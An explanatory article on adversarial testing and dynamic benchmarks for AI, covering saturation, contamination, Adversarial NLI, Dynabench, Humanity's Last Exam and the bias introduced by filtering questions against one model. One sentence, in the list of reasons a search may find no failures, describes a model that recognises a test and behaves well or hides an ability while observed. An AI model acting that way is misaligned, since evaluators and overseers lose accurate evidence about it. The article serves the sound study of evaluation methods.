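# Testing AI by Trying to Make It Fail: Adversarial Tasks, Dynamic Benchmarks and Red-Teaming

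## What does it mean to test an AI by trying to make it fail?

In adversarial testing, people search for inputs that make an AI system fail, sometimes with help from other machines. They see how the system responds, adjust, and try again, rather than working from a fixed list of questions. The test changes when the system does. Researchers use the method to find the limits of what a system can do. Developers also use it to look for dangerous behaviour in their products, which is usually called red-teaming. The method developed largely in response to problems with ordinary tests.

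### Fixed tests and how they wear out

The ordinary kind of test is the static benchmark, a fixed set of items that evaluators score the same way for every system. MMLU, for instance, consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. A developer runs a new model on all of them and reports the percentage it got right. A static benchmark costs little to run, anyone can repeat it, and models are easy to compare because they all answer the same questions.

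The first problem is saturation, which happens when scores climb so high that a test no longer separates the leading systems. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that when researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, they thought solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", but it saturated within a year. Scores on newer and much harder tests have risen just as fast. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By June, the company's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

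Note that a high score is not yet saturation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% on the same tier, so the test still told the two models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the five best models on a benchmark and compare the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance alone might produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of test items, then

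SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

S = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

where SE is the estimated error in the gap and S, the saturation index, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 90%. The error comes to about 4 percentage points, the 2-point gap lies well inside it, and S is 0.78, which counts as high. Had the fifth model scored 80%, S would be about 0.002. By this measure 29 of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed high or very high saturation.

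That count depends on dividing by √n in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues chose this over the standard n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the rest. With n, the error in the example shrinks to 0.4 points and S falls to almost zero. When they tested this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking from most to least saturated mostly held, so the ranking is more robust than the count.

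Older benchmarks tended to be somewhat more saturated, and larger ones less so. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak either way. Saturation can also be good news, because if a benchmark measures the skill it is meant to measure, the many models scoring near the top may have mastered that skill.

Models may also have seen the answers. Language models learn from huge quantities of text from the web, where test questions are often posted with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. A scraper may collect the benchmark's own files or a blog post that works through the problems. Training examples may borrow benchmark-style questions. Occasionally, someone adds the test items deliberately to raise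 a model's leaderboard ranking. Leaving the original files out of the training data does not solve the problem, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums, code repositories and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by deliberately contaminating some models. They trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had added between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to about ten copies and jumped at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the questions, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models. The experiment shows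 that recall alone can produce a high score, but it leaves open whether a large model would pick up some real skill along with the answers, because the models tested were tiny (at most 344 million parameters) and could not do competition mathematics at all.

Test questions also leak into training data outside the laboratory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe for base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it has answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order, with their answers, and in one case it reproduced a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's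 average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without the leak. A match is strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of matches does not establish that the training data were clean.

### Hunting for a failure

Adversarial testing avoids the problem of a leaked answer key because no key exists before the test. A person questions the live system and uses its answers to write the next question. Researchers keep the questions that the system fails, and they call this arrangement a model in the loop.

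In *Adversarial NLI*, for example, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to fool a language model. The model is given a passage and a statement, and has to decide whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. One passage defines a melee weapon as one used in direct hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The worker has to write a statement that the passage makes definitely incorrect, but that the model will label as definitely correct or neither.

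Suppose the worker begins with "A melee weapon is a weapon for hitting distant targets" (an invented example). The model correctly chooses the label "definitely incorrect". The worker sees how much probability the model gave to each label and learns that a flat contradiction is too easy. The next attempt is one a real worker wrote: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." Only half of that agrees with the passage, but the model labelled the whole sentence "definitely correct".

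So far the model and the worker only disagree, and the worker stands to earn a bonus if the model is wrong. Other people therefore read the passage and judge the statement for themselves. Without this check, a badly written question would look the same as a weakness in the model. In this case two of the three checkers agreed with the worker, and the third thought the passage left the matter open. That doubt is understandable, because the passage explains what melee weapons are for but never quite rules out other uses. The majority view prevailed, and the item went into the collection as a verified failure.

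### Where the idea came from

Testing a machine by trying to make it fail is older than the field of AI. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator chooses questions as the game goes on and can press wherever an answer looks weak.

A more practical version appeared in 2011 in *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. The paper considers a firm that filters web pages to keep advertisements from appearing next to hate speech. The firm wants to know which hateful pages its filter passes as harmless, but reviewing a random sample would turn up very few of them. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the filter gets 5% of each kind wrong, then 20,000 pages contain 20 hateful ones, and the filter misses one. Reviewers would have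 to read all 20,000 pages to be sure of finding it, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

Reviewers can do better by reading the pages where the filter is least certain, but they will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls these mistakes unknown unknowns. To find them, Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to submit pages they expected the filter to misclassify. Trusted judges checked each page, and the payment rose with the filter's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents.

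The filter had misclassified about 27% of the pages that workers submitted in the game, compared with 9% of the pages in a conventional sample spread across confidence levels. A quarter of the errors from the game were severe, meaning that the filter had been fully confident that an offensive page was harmless. The severity of the errors is more informative than the percentages, which overstate the game's advantage a little because they leave out the time workers spend looking for a page worth submitting.

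In 2017 language researchers ran the same thing as a contest in which "builders" entered systems and "breakers" wrote examples to make them fail. Nie and colleagues based their method partly on this contest and added repetition. After each round they trained a stronger system, partly on the examples the old one had got wrong, and had people try to make the new one fail. They proposed that such a test could be a "moving target" that, unlike a static benchmark, does not saturate. This kind of test is now usually called a dynamic benchmark.

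Searching for failures only once produces a hard test but does not keep it hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked experts for difficult academic questions and passed on to human reviewers only those that leading models could not answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, and 2,500 survived review to form the public exam. From then on, those questions were an ordinary static benchmark. The best score in the original paper was 8% on the full set, including questions with pictures. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

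### What a failure means

In a test of capability, a verified failure shows something the system cannot yet do, or at least not dependably. The question of dependability matters more as systems improve. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that are simple for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. When they had to succeed every time across a family of closely related tasks, the average was 85.8%. A single wrong answer from such a model may well be a lapse in something it can usually do.

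In a safety test, a single verified failure matters because it shows that a harm is possible. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99 times and complies on the hundredth, a patient attacker succeeds. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a filter that handles billions of pages will make "relatively infrequent" mistakes very often, and that even an isolated mistake can embarrass a company whose advertisement appears beside the misclassified page. For similar reasons, Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case deserves more attention than the average case when people rely on a system in critical settings.

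When testers find no failures in a capability test, people conclude that the system can do the task, and the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have extended this reasoning to general intelligence. When testers find none in a safety test, people conclude that the system will not do the harm they were testing for. Both conclusions need more support than they usually get.

### Finding a failure and finding none

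One verified failure is enough to show that a system can fail. If the filter passes one hateful page as harmless, it doesn't matter how skilled or lucky the tester was, or how long the search took.

A clean result, meaning a search that found no failures, depends on all of those things. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random pages from the filter that misses one hateful page in every 20,000 pages, there is about a 95% chance of finding no missed page. A perfect filter would always give a clean result, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two filters apart.

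Trying harder to make a system fail doesn't help if testers look for the wrong failures. An early version of *Beat the Machine* paid workers for any page that the hate-speech filter got wrong. They mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find. Anyone who counted only the missed hate speech from that round might have concluded that the filter was good, when the count was low because of the badly designed payment scheme. A redesign with a separate task for each kind of error got workers to look for the pages that mattered.

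The testers' skill matters in the same way. Nie and colleagues treat a falling rate of failures as a sign of a better model, but only "assuming constant annotator quality" and passages of constant difficulty. Kiela and colleagues expected that expert linguists would fool models much more often than the online workers had. If they were right, the same model could look better or worse depending on who tested it. We therefore can't conclude anything from a test that found no failures until we know how hard and how skillfully people looked.

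When testers report that they found nothing, at least five explanations are open, and more than one may be true of the same test:

- The system is sound. It has no failures of the kind the testers were after, or so few that they hardly matter.
- The testers were not good enough. They lacked the skill or the specialist knowledge to find the failures, or they were tired.
- They made too little effort. The failures were within their reach, and a longer search would have turned some up.
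- They looked in the wrong place. They may have tested short conversations in English when the failures come in long ones, or in another language.
- The system hid the fault. A model that recognises a test may behave well for as long as the test lasts, or hold back an ability that it has.

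## How are adversarial datasets collected, and what do their scores mean?

There are two main ways to collect an adversarial dataset. People can write questions while a live model answers them, and change their approach after each attempt. Or they can write the questions first, and the collectors then remove the ones current models answer correctly. Both methods leave questions that a particular model got wrong, which makes the scores harder to interpret than they look.

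### Writing against a live model

Adversarial NLI, the project behind the melee weapon example, used a live model. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The task is easy to score because it has only three possible answers, and anyone who understands a passage should be able to tell what follows from it.

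Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of collection, and each went like this:

1. A worker wrote statements for one passage and one target label until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out. The limit was five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones.
2. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why they thought it had failed.
3. Two other people checked the label. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie, and the researchers discarded the item if the writer and the checkers still could not agree.
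4. The researchers built the test set from verified errors only. They put most of the other examples, including those the model had got right, into the training data, trained a new model and began the next round against it.

Some workers wrote only for the test set, which let the researchers check whether a model did well merely because it had learned particular writers' habits. They found almost no difference.

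The target in the first round was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the second and third rounds it was RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same general design. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides.

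| Round | Model in the loop | Examples | Verified error rate | Tries, mean (median) | Seconds per verified error, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | about 19,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| 2 | RoBERTa | about 47,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | about 103,000 | 8.6% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | the same | about 20,000 | 6.9% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

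The error rate more than halved between the first and second rounds. The third round looks slightly easier for the workers because it included new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell again and workers needed more tries, although each success took about as long as before.

Checking mattered more as the model improved. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, and the checkers confirmed about three-fifths of these as real errors, compared with only about half in the later rounds. When a model rarely fails, a larger share of its apparent failures are mistakes by the person testing it.

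*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) examined what kinds of statement had fooled the models. A linguist spent several hundred hours reviewing 3,200 verified items and disagreed with the official label on only 2% to 3% of them. Around 60% of the items in every round relied on outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible. The share that required reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates, fell from 41% in the first round to 38% in the second and 20% in the third.

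Most of the drop in the share of items involving numbers came when the sources changed. About 40% of the Wikipedia items involved numbers, compared with 3.5% of the fiction items, so workers in the third round had fewer numbers to work with. The small drop between the first two rounds may have happened because the models had learned to handle numbers and workers had to try something else, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

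### Weak and strong opponents

Adversarial NLI changed the model, the training data and sometimes the passages from one round to the next, so we can't learn much from it about the effect of the opponent alone. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the instructions the same and changed only the opponent. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model then picked out its own answer. The model won if the two answers shared enough words, so it could win with "New York City" when the worker had highlighted "New York".

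The researchers did this with an older model called BiDAF, then BERT, then RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 successful questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59% of their attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%.

The questions that stronger models got wrong were also harder for people. Three other people tried to answer each test question, and at least one matched the writer's answer on 88% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers threw out the rest. On the remaining questions, people's answers scored 78.5 out of 100 for overlap with the official answer on the BiDAF set, and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. Some of these questions are probably difficult and others badly written, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that it gets harder to tell the two apart as the model improves.

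Questions written against a weak model quickly become outdated as tests. After training on examples from all three sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions BiDAF had answered incorrectly, not far below the human score, but only 52.7 on the questions RoBERTa itself had answered incorrectly. However, questions written against BiDAF were almost as useful for training RoBERTa as questions written against RoBERTa.

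### Dynabench

In 2021 Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a website for collecting such data continuously. A visitor could type in an example and immediately see how a current model responded and which words had influenced its answer. The site opened with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

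Its main measure was the validated model error rate, the number of model errors that other people confirmed divided by the total number of examples. This was 44% for hate speech and between 33% and 35% for the other three tasks. Kiela and colleagues took this as evidence that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing the tasks with each other, because the models and interfaces differed. The people writing the examples also differed, with trained analysts writing those for hate speech and online workers writing most of those for inference.

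Even within a single task, a verified error rate means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Dynabench's roughly 170,000 inference examples consisted of the Adversarial NLI data and about 1,000 new examples. Nie and colleagues had reported a verified error rate of 9.5% for the Adversarial NLI data, but the Dynabench figure was 33.2%. The new examples were too few to explain the difference, so the two teams presumably counted attempts in different ways.

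The method is expensive because many attempts fail and people have to check the rest. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two older inference datasets. Kiela and colleagues hoped the tests would last long enough to justify the cost. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later took over the platform.

### Writing first and filtering afterwards

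*Humanity's Last Exam* collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts, each writing in their own field, and used leading models to filter them. Short-answer questions passed if the models could not solve them, and multiple-choice questions passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

The experts had good reasons to keep trying. The prize fund was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, and anyone whose question made it into the exam could be a co-author of the paper. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the expert to change the question, for example by adding more answer choices. The experts could therefore learn from the model's answers, as the workers in Adversarial NLI did.

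After the filter, reviewers with graduate degrees helped the writers improve the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. This human review matters because a question can pass the filter if its answer key is wrong, even if it isn't hard. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. The models are marked wrong on all 20 and on 147 (15%) of the other 980. The filter keeps these 167 questions, so the share with wrong answers rises from 2% to 12%. The actual exam may have had this problem. In July 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues cite this analysis.

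In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 got the best score on the full exam, 8%, while the company's GPT-4o got 2.7%. Phan and colleagues write that these low scores are "partially by design", because they had tried to remove every question the models could answer. They think the scores were above zero mainly because models are inconsistent and sometimes guess correctly on a second attempt.

### Why a low score is partly an artefact

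Imagine two equally good models, A and B, that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each gets 200 wrong, but only 80 of those questions are the same for both.

Now suppose that the test's designers use A as the filter and keep only the 200 questions it failed. A scores 0% on the new test. B fails the 80 questions that both models got wrong but answers the other 120 correctly, so it scores 60%. If the designers had used B as the filter instead, the scores would be the other way round. In general, if A is the filter,

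B's score = 1 − (share of questions both models fail ÷ share A fails)

which here is 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.60. If A and B made exactly the same mistakes, B would also score 0%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only 40 failures, and B would get its usual 80%. So B's score depends heavily on how much it resembles A, and A's score says nothing at all about how good A is.

The same selection can make a model look overconfident. In the exam, Phan and colleagues also asked each model how sure it was of its answer, and found errors in the stated confidence of 73% to 89%. They treat this as a sign that the models were making things up, but some of the measured error must come from the way the questions were chosen. If A says it is 80% sure of every answer, its confidence is exactly right for the original 1,000 questions. On the 200 questions that survived the filter, A is never correct,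 so the same confidence looks far too high. The real models should probably still have shown more doubt on such hard questions.

Bartolo and colleagues measured part of this effect directly. They took the questions each model had failed and gave them to new copies of that model, with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. The original models had necessarily scored zero on these questions, but the new copies gave exactly the right answer to between 11% and 20% of them. Neither the method nor the training data had improved, so a rise of this size on a filtered test may not be progress.

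### Evidence of unfairness

Adversarial NLI reports a real case much like that of A and B. By the third round, Nie and colleagues had trained both BERT and RoBERTa on the examples from the first two rounds. On MNLI, an ordinary inference test, RoBERTa scored about 91% and BERT about 86%. On the third-round items, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 20% and BERT scored 33%, about what guessing among the three labels would give.

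Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 language models in turn, using a procedure called AFLite. In rough outline, the filtering model first turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then uses these numbers to train many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats these steps until few questions are left to remove.

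The filtered tests were harder. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full version of MNLI, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered by the strongest model.

But the filtering also changed the ranking. Models dropped several places on the version of the test that they had filtered, except for the weakest ones, which had little or no room to fall. None moved up. Phang and colleagues tested separately trained copies, so the handicap applied to the type of model and not just to the copy that did the filtering.

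The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of this is expected, because when a test is so hard that every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change the order. The unstable ranking is therefore weaker evidence against the method, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to decide which model is better.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each item in two of the datasets, and they mostly agreed on the easy items that the filter removed in its first pass. The remaining items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If people read a sentence in different ways, it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for giving the minority answer.

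This evidence comes mainly from automatic filtering. There is less evidence from questions that people write against a live model, because these datasets are expensive and researchers have made few of them. Phang and colleagues tested their models on two, Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions. They again saw signs that scores fell more for the model the questions were written against than for other models, but they didn't think two datasets were enough for a firm conclusion.

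How unfair a filter is depends on how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing many models' answers to the Adversarial NLI items. The two versions of RoBERTa that had served as opponents gave strongly correlated answers. Several models from other families also correlated strongly with one another, but their correlation with the RoBERTa family was slightly negative. A test built against one family may therefore be much easier for another.

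### Making the comparison fairer

One remedy is to use several models as opponents. Suppose the designers pick A or B at random for each of the 1,000 questions, and keep the question if the chosen model fails. They keep all 80 questions that both models fail and about half of the 240 that only one fails, for a total of about 200. A and B each get about 60 of these right, so the two equally good models now get the same score, about 30%, though this is still far below their usual 80%.

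Using several models as opponents only protects against weaknesses that the models don't share. The copies of RoBERTa in Adversarial NLI differed in their random starting points, which protected against the quirks of one copy but not against the weaknesses of RoBERTa in general. For a fourth round, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs.

How the designers combine the opponents also matters. If they keep only the questions that every opponent fails, as *Humanity's Last Exam* did with its short-answer questions, A and B both score zero on the 80 that remain. This is fair between A and B, but a third model that was no better than either would probably get some of the questions right and appear to be ahead of both. Kiela and colleagues accept that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. They argue that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in, but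 they don't guarantee it. Phang and colleagues add that using more opponents costs more and wouldn't resolve the disputed labels.

Another remedy is to mix in unfiltered questions. Kiela and colleagues recommend this because they want to measure both the average case and the worst case. If the designers add 200 unfiltered questions to the 200 that A failed, A's score rises from 0% to 40% and B's from 60% to 70%. The gap halves, but A still looks much worse than B. It seems better to report scores on the filtered and unfiltered questions separately. The unfiltered scores show that A and B are equally good on average, and the filtered ones show where A is weak.

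The simplest precaution, which Phang and colleagues recommend, is not to judge how hard the test is by the opponent's own score. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues thought the problem was not necessarily a big one yet, since results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. That is true of models trained on all three rounds. On the third-round items, BERT scored 43.5%, RoBERTa 44.4% and XLNet 48.3%. But RoBERTa's usual lead of about 5 points over BERT had shrunk to less than 1, so its handicap had probably not gone away.

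### Reading the scores today

The Adversarial NLI, *Beat the AI* and Dynabench scores are old and don't measure what current systems can do. The largest model in the study by Phang and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by today's standards. But the selection effect is arithmetic, so it applies just as much to a test built against a model released this year.

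*Humanity's Last Exam* shows how to interpret scores on such a test over time. Its starting score of 8% was artificially low because most of the experts' attempts failed to stump the models, so their unfiltered questions would have given a much higher score. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero were not strong evidence of progress.

A jump from 8% to 15% might reflect little more than a change of model, but a score above 50%, which Phan and colleagues thought models might reach by the end of 2025, is much stronger evidence of a real gain in ability. The filter removed questions that earlier models could answer, but it did not help later models answer the rest, which typically need graduate-level knowledge and which the writers had designed to resist a simple web search. If the answer keys still contain many mistakes, some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct.

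## Does repeating the search keep producing harder tests and better models?

Dynamic benchmarks are meant to produce a harder test and a better model with each round of searching and retraining, but the evidence that they do is mixed. A theoretical analysis guarantees progress for three rounds but not beyond. An experiment that ran for 20 rounds found a benefit only after the fourth. A large randomised study found that training on adversarial questions often made models worse at answering other kinds of question.

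### The cycle as mathematics

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the cycle formally. Let D be all the cases that matter, each with its natural frequency, and let D₀ be the distribution of cases in the starting dataset. In each round t, counting from zero:

1. Developers train a classifier hₜ on the current distribution Dₜ.
2. People find the cases in D that hₜ gets wrong. These make up the adversarial distribution Aₜ.
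3. The organisers mix the original data with all the errors so far, in equal parts, for the next round:

Dₜ₊₁ = (D₀ + A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₜ) / (t + 2)

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case, and the majority wins. The cycle succeeds if this vote has a low error rate on D.

The assumptions are generous: a perfect classifier exists, developers always find a classifier whose error rate on the current mix is at most ε, people find every error it makes, and there is enough data that chance plays no role. Real projects fall short of these assumptions, which makes the negative results more worrying. The aim is to get the error rate well below ε, because the last few errors may include the cases that matter most in use.

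If ε were zero, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, and a majority vote of three would always be right. If ε is 1% and the starting data match D, the first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Its errors make up half of the next mix, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them, or 0.02% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the first and third classifiers share errors on at most 0.03% of cases, and the second and third on at most 0.06%. The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers are, so its error rate is at most the sum of these limits, 0.11%, or 11ε². If the starting data differ from D, this total limit is higher.

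| Design | Models trained | Guaranteed maximum error (if ε = 1%) | Minimum error in the worst case (if ε = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | 1 | ε (1%) | ε (1%) |
| Simple cycle, three rounds | 3 | 11ε² (0.11%) | ε²/8 (0.00125%) |
| Simple cycle, more rounds | any number | no better guarantee | ε²/8 (0.00125%) |
| Two-level design | 9 | 543ε³ (0.054%) | ε³/2 (0.00005%) |

The worst case for the simple cycle stays at ε²/8 no matter how many rounds the organisers run or how they weight them, which is what "no provable benefit after the third round" means. But 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, so later rounds could still help.

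In the two-level design, the organisers run a three-round cycle, collect the errors of its majority vote, and start a second three-round cycle from a mix that includes those errors. They do this once more, then take a majority vote of the three cycles' majority votes. The guaranteed error is of order ε³ rather than ε², but the constant is so large that the guarantee improves only when ε is below about 2%. The guaranteed error is half that of the simple cycle when ε is 1%, and one-twentieth when ε is 0.1%. Shirali and colleagues think adding further levels may be impractical.

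### Why progress can stall

In an example with ε = 10% and 800 equally likely cases, the first classifier gets 20 wrong, including one we can call X. The next mix is half original data and half these 20 errors.

The second classifier fixes 19 of the 20 old errors but still gets X wrong, and it makes 19 new errors. It is wrong on 2.5% of the original data (20 of 800) and 5% of the old errors (1 of 20), which averages 3.75%. That is well under 10%, so the developers have done as well as the theory assumes.

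In each of the first 20 rounds, the new classifier can make 19 new errors and also get X wrong. The vote corrects the new errors because only one classifier makes each of them. But every classifier is wrong about X, so from the third round on the vote is wrong on 1 case in 800, which is exactly ε²/8.

By the 21st round, the mix gives equal weight to the original data and each of 20 batches of errors. A new classifier that repeated all of the first one's errors would fail all of one batch, 5% of each of the other 19 and 2.5% of the original data, or 9.4% of the mix. That is still under 10%, so old mistakes can return. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones.

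In this example, the people searching find X in every round. Progress still stalls because X is a small part of what they find, and developers can do well overall without fixing it.

One remedy is to give extra weight to the cases the combined classifiers still get wrong, as in the standard technique of boosting. In theory this reduces the error to zero, but the versions that Shirali and colleagues examined are either very slow or need a weight for every possible case.

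The example is a worst case, so they also simulated the cycle to see how often something similar happens. They used small image and language classifiers, and kept only examples that a similar classifier had already got right, so zero error was possible. In 100 runs on images and 50 on sentence pairs, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs tended to end worse when the early classifiers shared errors that the vote also made, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.68. The models were tiny and a computer found the errors, so this is evidence about the cycle itself and not about human testers.

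Wrong or disputed labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10% of cases have random labels, and a classifier gets half of them wrong, along with correctly labelled cases that make up 1% of the total. Five of every six errors then have random labels. If errors make up half of the next mix, and the other half still has 10% random labels, the share of random labels rises from 10% to about 47% in a single round. The human checks in Adversarial NLI were meant to prevent this, but they can't settle cases where people really disagree.

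### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the cycle for 20 rounds, when earlier projects had stopped after one to three. They could afford this because they used only ten passages, on subjects such as yellow fever experiments and the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements, and the model judged whether the passage made each one definitely correct. There were three arms, each with its own workers:

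- **No model.** Workers wrote statements without seeing a model's answers.
- **Static model.** Workers tried to fool the same version of RoBERTa in every round.
- **Dynamic model.** Workers tried to fool a version of RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after each round on everything collected in that arm so far.

Each arm produced 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. About 7,000 to 7,700 statements per arm remained after other workers checked the labels.

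To compare the three arms, eight researchers wrote a separate test of 1,000 statements about the same passages. They wrote it without a model in the loop, so it wasn't biased against any arm. Workers then labelled the statements, and the team removed 21 that too many workers got wrong.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements from the arm with no model produced the best model. Its accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving. After 20 rounds, the dynamic arm's model was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The static arm's model came in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

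The search also kept producing harder items. In the last round, one worker with no model to fool wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker in the dynamic arm fooled the model with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting. Sentences grew more complex from round to round only in the dynamic arm. Statements in that arm also contained fewer clues to their labels. A model that saw only the statements guessed 70% of the labels correctly in the dynamic arm, compared with 75% in the arm with no model.

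However, the improvement did not carry over to two outside tests of the same skill, where the models from all three arms scored about the same as each other and as the model they had started from. Workers fooled the dynamic model less and less often, but it was still wrong on 15.6% of the expert-written statements, compared with 6.8% for people, even though it had been trained thousands of times on the same ten passages.

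### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool the model BERT, questions meant to fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model to fool. All the workers drew on the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions come from the task rather than from who chose to do it.

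The researchers then trained models on equally sized sets of questions. For each model that question writers had tried to fool, one set contained only the questions that fooled it, and another was a random sample of all attempts on the same passages, successful or not. This table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set of about 11,000 questions.

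| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (arithmetic on a text, also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SearchQA (trivia) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

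Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them on others. The harm was greater for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside tests when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. Many of the gaps narrowed when the researchers added the new questions to an existing set of 23,100 ordinary ones.

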